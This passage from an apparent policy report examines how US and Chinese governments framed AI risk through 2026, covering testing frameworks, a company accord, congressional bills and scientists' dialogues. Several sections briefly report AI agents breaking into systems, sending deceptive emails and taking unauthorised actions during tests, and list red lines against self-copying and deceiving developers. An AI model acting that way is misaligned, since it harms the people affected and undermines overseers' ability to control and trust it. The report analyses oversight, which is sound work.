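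The voluntary testing framework that officials finished in August is still known mainly through leaks. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Models that anyone can download appear to be exempt. This is a strange gap in a security policy, since the Chinese models that worry Washington most are downloadable, though the US government could hardly expect a Chinese developer to submit a model for testing.

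During the review of up to 30 days, submitted models would reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and the company's own employees would have limited access. These restrictions would help against loss of control, whatever their purpose. Companies often use new models internally before anyone outside has tested them, and an unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. However, officials reportedly want models that are as close as possible to launch, so much of the internal use would happen before the review.

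Under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outsider can catch mistakes and that the government has not published criteria for choosing trusted partners. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already do secret work for the Pentagon, check the evaluations. This would keep the details from adversaries while ending the NSA's monopoly.

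A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy by arguing that there was little to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He thought the framework's real use was to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If he is right, the tests help American hackers as well as American defences, and passing one does not show that a model is safe.

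Test results could be kept secret even before AI testing was labeled a security matter. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Biden-era agreements didn't provide for public transparency about tests either, and didn't include every frontier company. But the institute chose to publish some results in 2024. Under a classified benchmark, officials can no longer choose to publish the most important measurements.

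### Runaway agents and the autumn accord

The disclosures of July and August gave officials real cases of AI systems doing things nobody had asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic reported break-ins by their models, and Meta soon reported one too. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, including sending deceptive emails. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. Later, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), AI agents tried to hack into federal databases.

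Employees of AI companies then called on governments in an open letter to slow, or "pace", frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues discuss the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They weren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, but thought the government should prepare for it by deciding when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. They also recommended extending the American lead over China to give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. In 2024, Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument for a lead.

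Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wrote publicly about loss of control and called for pacing. Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump blamed "negative forces" for such concerns and had repeatedly called AI warnings a hoax.

He nevertheless invited the companies' leaders to the White House. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that he ordered officials to use for AI the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to:

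1. monitor its models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack or enter systems "in unintended ways"
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
3. hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them too
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the results

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. The clause about unintended hacking addresses the summer's incidents almost directly, and "alignment" is a term safety researchers use, which the president is unlikely to have supplied. The companies' leaders had been using it for years, and some of them had learned it from the researchers they employed. So researchers probably influenced the wording, but through the companies and only after incidents had made the subject hard to avoid. Trump had a further reason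 to appear to be doing something, because midterm elections were five weeks away and voters were already angry about data centres.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that the accord is voluntary, like the 2023 commitments. It is stronger on auditing but drops bias and other social harms. The signatories conceded only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the promises into law.

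### The task force and the testing centre

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days to report.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the president's science advisers to evaluate risks in three areas. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* adds that the task force did not discuss new laws but will work out how laboratories should warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to Hindustan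 Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter does raise the question of whether such warnings should be legally required. It also calls for a report on civil liberties and on the consequences of excessive regulation.

Scott Kupor, one of the vice chairs, said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, and that officials should be able to verify what auditors find. In the same interview, summarised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he rejected a general slowdown, arguing that adversaries would carry on. He acknowledged concerns about controlling more capable systems but said safeguards would evolve alongside the technology.

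Verification needs testers, but the government's main testing team still had no permanent director and had been renamed again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cites two anonymous former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. When the story appeared in early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises under the accord.

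Critics quoted in the story fear that politics will now affect the findings, or that officials will soften them to suit the industry. Others think the centre could gain prominence and money from being closer to the president. Soviet physicists had more influence once they could reach Gorbachev directly. But in Britain, the prime minister read the testers' warning aloud to a parliamentary committee. An American warning could now reach the White House without being made public, and the public would not know whether the testers had said anything about loss of control.

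### Which risks each document covered

The table compares the documents about dangers from AI models. It leaves out the chip rules, which restrict hardware, and NSPM-11, which mainly governs how security agencies use AI. "Tested" includes tests and audits that companies agreed to voluntarily, and "required" means someone had a duty to act.

| Document | Hacking | Biological or chemical weapons | Loss of control | Social harms |
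|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments, 2023 | Tested | Tested | Tested (self-copying) | Tested (bias) |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Required (reports on tests) | Required (reports on tests) | Required (reports on tests) | Required of federal agencies |
| Security memorandum (NSM-25), 2024 | Tested | Tested | Tested | Required of security agencies |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Tested | Tested | Named, with funding for research proposed | Jobs named, guidance on bias cut |
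| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Tested | Tested | Absent from the reported areas | Absent from the reported areas |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Tested, with existing grants sought for defence | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Accord, September 2026 | Tested | Tested | Tested (unintended hacking) | Absent |
| Task force, October 2026 | Named | Named | Named | Named (civil liberties) |

Two results fit the prediction that a security frame favours attention to misuse by an identifiable attacker. Hacking appears in every row of the table, and it is the only risk for which officials sought grant money in 2026. Policy on social harms went from binding duties under Biden to almost nothing.

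Biological weapons fit this pattern less well, because the June order does not mention biology even though a terrorist with a pathogen is as clear an enemy as a hacker. The simplest explanation is that officials wrote the order in response to Mythos's hacking ability, which had just frightened them. They may also have thought that CAISI's agreements already covered biology.

The Biden documents are a bigger problem for the prediction. NSM-25 was a national security document that provided for tests of whether models could act maliciously on their own. Executive Order 14110 used a defence law to make companies report on loss of control. So a security frame does not by itself exclude loss-of-control risk. The president and his advisers changed in 2025, but officials kept talking about national security. A defender of the theory could reply that Biden's officials used risk logic and Trump's used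 threat logic. That may be true, but the argument is circular if the two administrations are classified only after reading their documents.

Concern about loss of control then returned in September 2026 under the same president, which suggests that the summer's incidents caused it. The companies promised that their models wouldn't hack in unintended ways, but they made no specific promise about models that deceive their testers or copy themselves, which the 2023 documents had covered. Security officials seem to have accepted loss of control as a concern where the damage looks like an attack.

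The task force's review is the most direct counterexample, since the country's intelligence chief is leading work on "model control". But that phrase could mean control over what a model does or control over who gets hold of it, and the task force's interest in breaches and jailbreaks fits the second meaning at least as well. Even under the first meaning, the review so far counts only as a mention, the weakest of the five measures of attention. It would count for much more if the task force recommended compulsory tests for loss of control when it reports in early 2027.

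### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress could make such tests compulsory, but had not done so by early December. Members had been drafting laws since at least June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework that same week, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders. The company called its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would build on laws states had already passed or were considering. Legislators therefore had a company's complete proposal from the start.

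By August, Trahan was co-sponsoring another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. She argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", rather than in the national security apparatus. She explicitly rejected the June order's approach, although she was worried about many of the same models.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) counts three major proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as Crowell & Moring described it in October, includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

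The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest on loss of control. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Under such a law, a company in Hugging Face's position could sue without showing that any person meant to break in. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

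A separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, addresses social harms. It would require evaluations of certain AI systems before deployment, but it has not passed either. States have moved faster than Congress. Several now require AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. The binding rules that American developers face therefore come mostly from governments with no responsibility for national security.

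Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. He has so far rejected new regulation, arguing that it would help China.

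## Case report: China and the scientists' international dialogues

Trump's argument that regulation would help China assumes that China wouldn't accept similar limits. Since 2023, a group of scientists from the US and China has tried to change that by taking the same warnings to both governments.

*Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a thesis at William & Mary in the United States, uses the theory of epistemic communities to compare the AI safety movement in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. Kalish found that the researchers and advocates had many of the features the theory requires but gained no lasting influence on policy in either country. In the United States, Biden's officials were receptive at first, but political division and pressure to deregulate later prevailed. In China, the state supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts places in its institutions, but its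 policy put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish attributes these outcomes to great-power competition, in which states sideline even a strong expert community when its advice conflicts with their pursuit of power.

Competition doesn't explain the American case well. Biden's officials also wanted a large lead over China, yet they made companies report tests for deception. The rivalry changed little between 2024 and 2025, but policy changed a lot, so the election is a better explanation. In China, the Communist Party would want ideological control over chatbots even without a foreign rival.

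### What Beijing means by security

Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the disputed renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute would hardly show in translation. In 2014 Xi Jinping announced a "holistic" concept of national security, which covers the economy, culture, technology and society as well as the armed forces. Its foundation is political security, which includes the Communist Party's hold on power.

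Scientists can reach the party's top leaders through the Politburo's study sessions, where invited experts lecture. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured on AI, and Xi told the members that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. But the party picks the lecturer and the subject, so a lecture is better evidence of access than of influence.

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng traced this to old anxieties about China's technology and to the regime's need for security. This kind of security argument can speed up AI development, because falling behind is one of the dangers. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found both anxieties in China's reaction to ChatGPT.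 Officials feared losing ground to the United States and feared for the party's ideology, and they introduced rules on generative AI to preserve stability at home.

The results look odd compared with the American and British cases. Chinese policymakers worry most about political and social risks, according to *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US and its technology leaders are* (Chan, 2026). They don't want chatbots to say the wrong thing about Taiwan, make fake videos of leaders, harm children or create psychological dependence. Before releasing most new public models, developers must register them with the government and pass a series of tests. Neither the US nor the UK requires such tests for any risk.

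Some social harms therefore get the strongest rules in China, although the theory of threat logic predicts that a security frame will neglect them. The theory can still explain this if analysts first ask what survival means to a particular state. A party that fears unrest will treat a social harm as a threat if it could cause unrest. This security frame still leaves out harms done by the state itself. Yoshua Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that politicians' use of AI to strengthen their hold on power gets too little attention. An agency whose job is to protect the ruling party is unlikely to give this problem more attention.

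Loss of control has entered official language more recently. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. It is unclear whether he meant the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in the party's leading theoretical journal used a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgment and power. MIRI, an American institute that works on extreme AI risk, collects other official remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including one about making sure that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments". These are only mentions, and MIRI was looking for encouraging ones.

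In September 2026 Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of risks and recommends safeguards. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* concludes that Beijing takes the possibility seriously enough to plan for it but regards AI as governable through standards, assessments and outside testing. Chan suggests that Beijing is calm partly because Chinese companies have less computing power and so think rapid self-improvement by AI is still far off, a view policymakers seem to share. If so, US export controls may have made Chinese officials less worried about loss of control.

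### From Ditchley Park to London

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a sustained attempt to reach both governments. Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first one with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. At each meeting the participants discuss a danger for a few days and agree on a statement.

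| Meeting | Main danger | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and systems that escape human control | Register powerful models, audit their developers, and shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Systems that cross five red lines | No copying or improving themselves without human approval, no undue power seeking, no help with weapons of mass destruction, no serious cyberattacks, no deceiving their creators |
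| Venice, September 2024 | Global catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Emergency plans, safety cases from developers, and research on checking other countries' claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Systems that deceive their developers | Compulsory safety evaluations, and red lines that countries can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Tests before release under a legal compact, limited access to the most dangerous models, and screening of DNA orders |

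The Oxford requests were expensive. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes a call for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which no government has required.

The participants include officials and executives as well as scientists. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories in Beijing, among them British officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Executives from ByteDance and Zhipu, two Chinese AI developers, also signed. Afterwards the scientists met senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. That account comes from the organisers, and expressing enthusiasm doesn't commit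 officials to any action.

The scientists' message has moved towards security. In 2023 they wrote that AI might pose "an existential risk to humanity". Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that in London they warned of "unprecedented risks to critical infrastructure and national security". They left loss of control to the last paragraph. Claude Mythos had appeared that month, so the scientists may have been responding to what models could now do rather than changing tactics.

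Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals, so the scientists could name an attacker in the London statement without naming a rival state. They then asked the United States and China in particular to coordinate. The nuclear scientists had also succeeded best with an argument that each side could accept out of self-interest. The drawback is that governments could carry out most of the London requests and still have no rule for AI systems that act on their own.

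### Tracing the scientists' words

If the dialogues influenced policy, some of their language should appear in official texts. The closest match to the Beijing red lines is the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee issued six months later. It warned that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. But Western testers were already studying self-copying, so the drafters could have found the idea elsewhere.

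The phrase "global public good," used at the Venice dialogue to describe AI safety, was later applied to AI itself. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to cooperate on safety, separately from their competition over capabilities. Ten months later, Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that AI can be an international public good. China Daily (2025) then cited Bengio for the view that AI products should be global public goods, and called for openness. Bengio has described advanced AI as both a public good and a global risk. The passage left out the risk, which suits a country whose companies let anyone download their models. The scientists at the Oxford dialogue had wanted governments to register even open-source copies of powerful models.

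The phrase "public goods" is weak evidence because Chinese diplomats had long used it for other projects, such as the Belt and Road investment programme. The China AI Safety and Development Association is better evidence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a few scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese experts made safety a legitimate subject for policy when they attended Bletchley and signed the 2023 extinction statement, though it ranked below economic growth. After Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes, experts with international connections built a Chinese body that could take part in the global discussion. Their success may have depended as much on concern for China's standing as on fear of AI, because China would otherwise have had no counterpart to the foreign institutes.

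### The International AI Safety Report

The founders of the dialogues also worked on the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments at Bletchley requested. Bengio chairs it, and Russell, Yao and Zhang have served as senior advisers. An official who hears the same warning from both efforts is therefore hearing it partly from the same people.

For the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues, more than 100 experts, had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. When Bengio told Transformer that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair. Bengio holds both roles, which Roger Pielke recommends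 keeping apart.

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, backed the first edition in January 2025, according to ABC News' *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks, experts say*. A year later, China backed the second edition but the United States declined to, according to the newsletter post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). By then the experts had found stronger evidence for several risks, so the science doesn't explain the American withdrawal.

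Peter Kyle's letter about the renamed British institute is the clearest use of the report's wording. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers* describes Singapore's digital minister and the British institute's director discussing the second edition with its authors. Both governments already paid for safety research, so a Chinese plan or an American order that quoted the report would be much better evidence that it can influence a rival.

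### The rivals begin to talk

Trump and Xi agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. In Washington in September, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who set up the talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, said in November that the two countries would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

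Kalish's thesis holds up well on the largest question, because neither government agreed to slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) notes that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too. Each side also suspected that restraint would help the other. China Daily, for example, called the American companies' proposed slowdown a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance.

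However, Chinese authorities released their new safety framework on the same day as that editorial. A day later, a foreign ministry spokesman called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Beijing rejected the Americans' proposal but accepted part of the concern behind it. That favours the dialogues' method, since Yao and Zhang can raise the same concern without appearing to speak for an American company.

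The incident channel is a modest version of what the Venice scientists wanted, but real incidents are a more obvious reason for it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the channel would likely be used if an agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. That criterion would cover loss of control even if no hostile person were involved.

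In November Trump and Xi also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Meanwhile the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips and to rented computing power abroad. The Treasury, which is in charge of cooperating with China, also wrote that rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

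Great-power competition can't fully explain why governments neglect expert advice. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations, held before an international meeting on AI governance, that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI. Most of the world's governments are not competing to lead in AI, so many probably just want its benefits.

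In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which would eventually be public. This was much more than the two leaders had agreed to. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the European Union's technology chief had said days earlier that existing EU law was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

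### What rivals can safely share

A serious objection to scientific cooperation is that safety research can make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and it helped make ChatGPT a successful product. An American official could reasonably fear that the next such method would help a Chinese laboratory catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is already close enough to believe it can catch up.

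Information can also leak in less obvious ways. The questions in a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons can reveal which steps an attacker would find hardest. Test results can reveal what an unreleased model can do. An inspector who visits a data centre to check that a promise is being kept can also look for ways to break in.

Researchers who study cooperation between rivals have therefore compared topics by whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They consider verification methods and shared protocols among the more suitable topics. A protocol can specify how to run a test without including the dangerous questions. Verification is useful to both sides because neither will trust a promise it can't check. The Venice scientists hoped for methods that would let a country confirm a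 developer's claims without seeing its secrets. Such methods still need a lot of research, and hardware that reports on one country's chips could become a target for spies.

Agreeing on problems and vocabulary is safer still. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists topics that need research, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Western and Chinese scientists helped steer the 2026 edition. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) cites a bilateral glossary of AI terms as another example, and argues that research ties grew stronger while cooperation on policy broke down. Scientists may have been able to continue working together partly because they shared little that either government wanted to keep secret.

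Dialogue also gives each side information about the other. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials defend the talks because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Congress, but a Chinese official could see it as a reason to stay away. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on earlier informal diplomacy to advise organisers on running such meetings. They thought the meetings were a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, though Heide helped to organise the first of these dialogues and now runs the group behind them.

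The incident channel will show how much the governments themselves are willing to reveal. Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. An American official who warned Beijing about an escaped AI agent would have to describe it well enough for Chinese engineers to find it, and might have to explain how it got in.

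## Text analysis: how official language describes AI

Researchers who want to know how officials describe AI count frames across many texts. A rare phrase like "global public good" can be followed by hand from one document to the next, but "security" is much too common for that.

### How researchers count frames

The easiest method is a keyword search. A researcher lists terms that signal a frame, such as "arms race" for competition, and a program marks every text that contains one of them. The program marks "we are in an arms race" and "the arms race is a myth" the same way.

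In hand coding, a person reads each passage and labels it with codes such as "adversary" or "regulation". A reader can recognise a denial, or a threat described in unusual words. But two readers may label the same passage differently, so careful researchers have several people code a sample and report how often the coders agree.

Researchers can then count co-occurrence, meaning how often two codes apply to the same passage. If "adversary" often appears with "militarization" and "risk" with "regulation", the texts probably contain two different ways of talking about security. Raw counts can mislead because two very common codes will often appear together by chance.

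Researchers now use language models for some of this analysis. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores AI policies on five aims, including national security and civil rights. According to the paper, the scores measure how much a policy emphasises each aim, not whether the policy works.

How often official documents mention a topic can be a poor guide to policy. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 US government documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 and found that officials brought up ethics very often but seldom turned it into specific measures. Most of their proposals were for things like research funding, military needs and technical training. Even some of the ethical proposals had a commercial purpose, such as making AI trustworthy so that more consumers would adopt it. A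 word count alone would have overstated the influence of AI ethics advocates.

### News articles and tweets before ChatGPT

Two large keyword studies cover the years before most governments took an interest in AI safety. The first, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), was written for the think tank CSET and searched more than seven million articles from US news sources. Of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, 3,207 used at least one of four frames.

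| Frame | What it says about AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Countries or companies are racing to develop it | 1,702 | 728 |
| Economic gold rush | It will create great wealth | 670 | 337 |
| World without work | It will replace workers | 688 | 301 |
| Killer robots | It will let weapons choose their own targets | 480 | 96 |

In 2020 the competition frame was about as common as the other three combined, which had 734 uses. But it appeared in only 1.3% of that year's AI articles, and its share had peaked in 2015. More than 95% of AI articles used none of the four frames, often because they were just reporting on a company's business.

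The competition frame covers companies competing for customers or staff as well as rivalry between states. More than a fifth of its uses came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. The database left out the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post.

The search probably also missed many frames. When Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 of the AI articles, they found six where the program had missed a frame. If that rate held for all the articles without a recorded frame, the program missed about 2,900, nearly as many as it found. Six articles are too few for a precise estimate. The near tie in 2020 could change if the program missed some frames more often than others. The program also counted the phrase "existential risk" as a sign of the killer robots frame, so the results can't show how often journalists discussed loss of control.

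The second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), examined whether the public influences what Congress says about AI. The "public" here means people who used the hashtag #AI on Twitter. The study classified messages by frame: ethics covers concerns such as bias, human rights and safety, innovation covers economic growth, and competition covers rivalry with China. A message could count towards more than one frame.

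| Source, 2017–2019 | All AI messages | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tweets | 4,895,518 | 242,804 | 925,642 | 189,640 |
| Tweets from Congress | 1,477 | 413 | 417 | 187 |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 3,921 | 5,170 | 3,957 |

The rows are hard to compare because a newspaper article is much longer than a tweet and therefore more likely to contain a keyword. Changes within a row are more informative. Over the three years, the share of congressional AI tweets with ethics keywords rose from almost zero to about half, and the share with competition keywords rose from almost zero to about a quarter.

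Schiff used two kinds of time-series model to find out who was leading whom. Both account for each group's own past pattern, because two rising trends will look related even if neither affects the other. The first kind tests whether weeks with unusually many public tweets also had unusually many tweets from Congress. The second uses the previous two weeks of public tweets, congressional tweets and New York Times articles to predict the next week. If past public tweets improve the prediction for Congress, that counts as the public leading.

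By this standard, the public did lead Congress on AI in general. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, members of Congress posted about 22% more AI tweets than in an average week. When Congress tweeted more, the public's tweets rose by only about 2%.

The lead was similar for innovation, at 20%, but the models showed no reliable lead for ethics or competition. The estimate for ethics was 13%, but Congress averaged only two ethics tweets a week, so a result that size could easily have arisen by chance, and a small effect may have gone undetected. The estimate for competition was below 4%. The models also don't account for outside events, so the public may seem to lead Congress when it only reacted sooner to the same news.

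Congress therefore talked more about ethics and rivalry with China without any clear pressure from the public. Experts, companies or security officials may have been responsible, but Schiff did not measure their influence. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release.

### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study is more relevant to security framing. They used 30 codes to analyze 25 texts from US government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and the news media. They mainly compare President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 with a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress.

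| Code | Share of codings in the order | Share of codings in the Commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The text analysis concludes that the order mainly used risk logic, which calls for precautions, while the Commission used threat logic, which names an enemy. More generally, security bodies tended to talk about adversaries, while scientists mostly talked about protecting humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay was an exception because it presented the United States as under threat from China.

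It is unclear which of the Commission's reports the paper coded. Its reference list gives the interim report of November 2019, but the paper counts 696 references to China, which is a lot for an interim report. The coded text may have been the much longer final report of 2021. Both reports came from the same body, so the contrast with Biden's order would probably hold for either, but the exact percentages might not.

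A bigger problem is that the two documents had different purposes. An executive order consists largely of instructions, so it is bound to discuss rules, and a national security commission is bound to discuss defence. The subject matters even when a document isn't advocating a policy. In the same study, "militarization" made up 43.7% of the codings in a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, whose job is to inform Congress. A fairer test would compare documents of the same type, such as two presidents' executive orders. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did examine orders from Trump's first term. One from 2019 stressed protecting the American advantage in AI, but another from 2020 was closer to risk logic, so they left open whether the president's politics explained the difference.

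The sample is also small and hand-picked. The researchers looked for government texts that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the results can't show how common security language is across government. They did include texts that didn't fit the pattern, such as a State Department statement that didn't treat AI as a security matter. But they don't report testing whether a second person would have assigned the same codes.

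The co-occurrence counts better show whether security talk goes with regulation. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" only once. The "risk" code was much more common, but that doesn't explain the gap, because "regulation" accompanied about 6% of the uses of "risk" and 0.4% of the uses of "adversary". "Militarization" did the reverse, accompanying about 2% of the uses of "risk" and 7% of the uses of "adversary". American writers were thus much less likely to discuss regulation in passages that warned about enemies than in passages about risk. With only 25 texts, however, a few long documents could account for most of the difference.

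### What companies told Congress and the White House

AI companies have used security language to argue directly about regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, grouping statements by theme instead of counting words. The largest group of witnesses came from the technology industry. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies serve the nation's interests and values.

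Witnesses often used the third idea to argue for light regulation. The head of a company that detects deepfakes warned senators against copying China's rules. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, treated national security and misuse as reasons for caution, but said these concerns had to be balanced against keeping the American lead.

Leach argues that such nationalism shuts out criticism of AI, but the quotations are selected examples and don't show how common the argument was. Senators also had other reasons for rejecting strict measures. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, doubted that a pause would happen, because AI had become a "gold rush".

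In February 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses companies' replies to illustrate what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

| Company | Security argument | Request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | China's Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and state AI laws could weaken national security | A voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a patchwork of state laws |
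| Google | The world is in an AI competition that policy will decide | A federal framework that overrides state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | China is making progress on powerful AI with military uses | Government capacity to assess powerful models quickly, and fewer barriers to deploying AI |
| Amazon | Open markets and technological dynamism serve national security best | Policies that promote both |

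OpenAI and Google fit Abiri's argument well. Anthropic fits it less well, because it used the rivalry with China partly to argue for more testing. Its request for fewer barriers may also have been narrower than a call to remove safety rules. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, describes Anthropic as wanting defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

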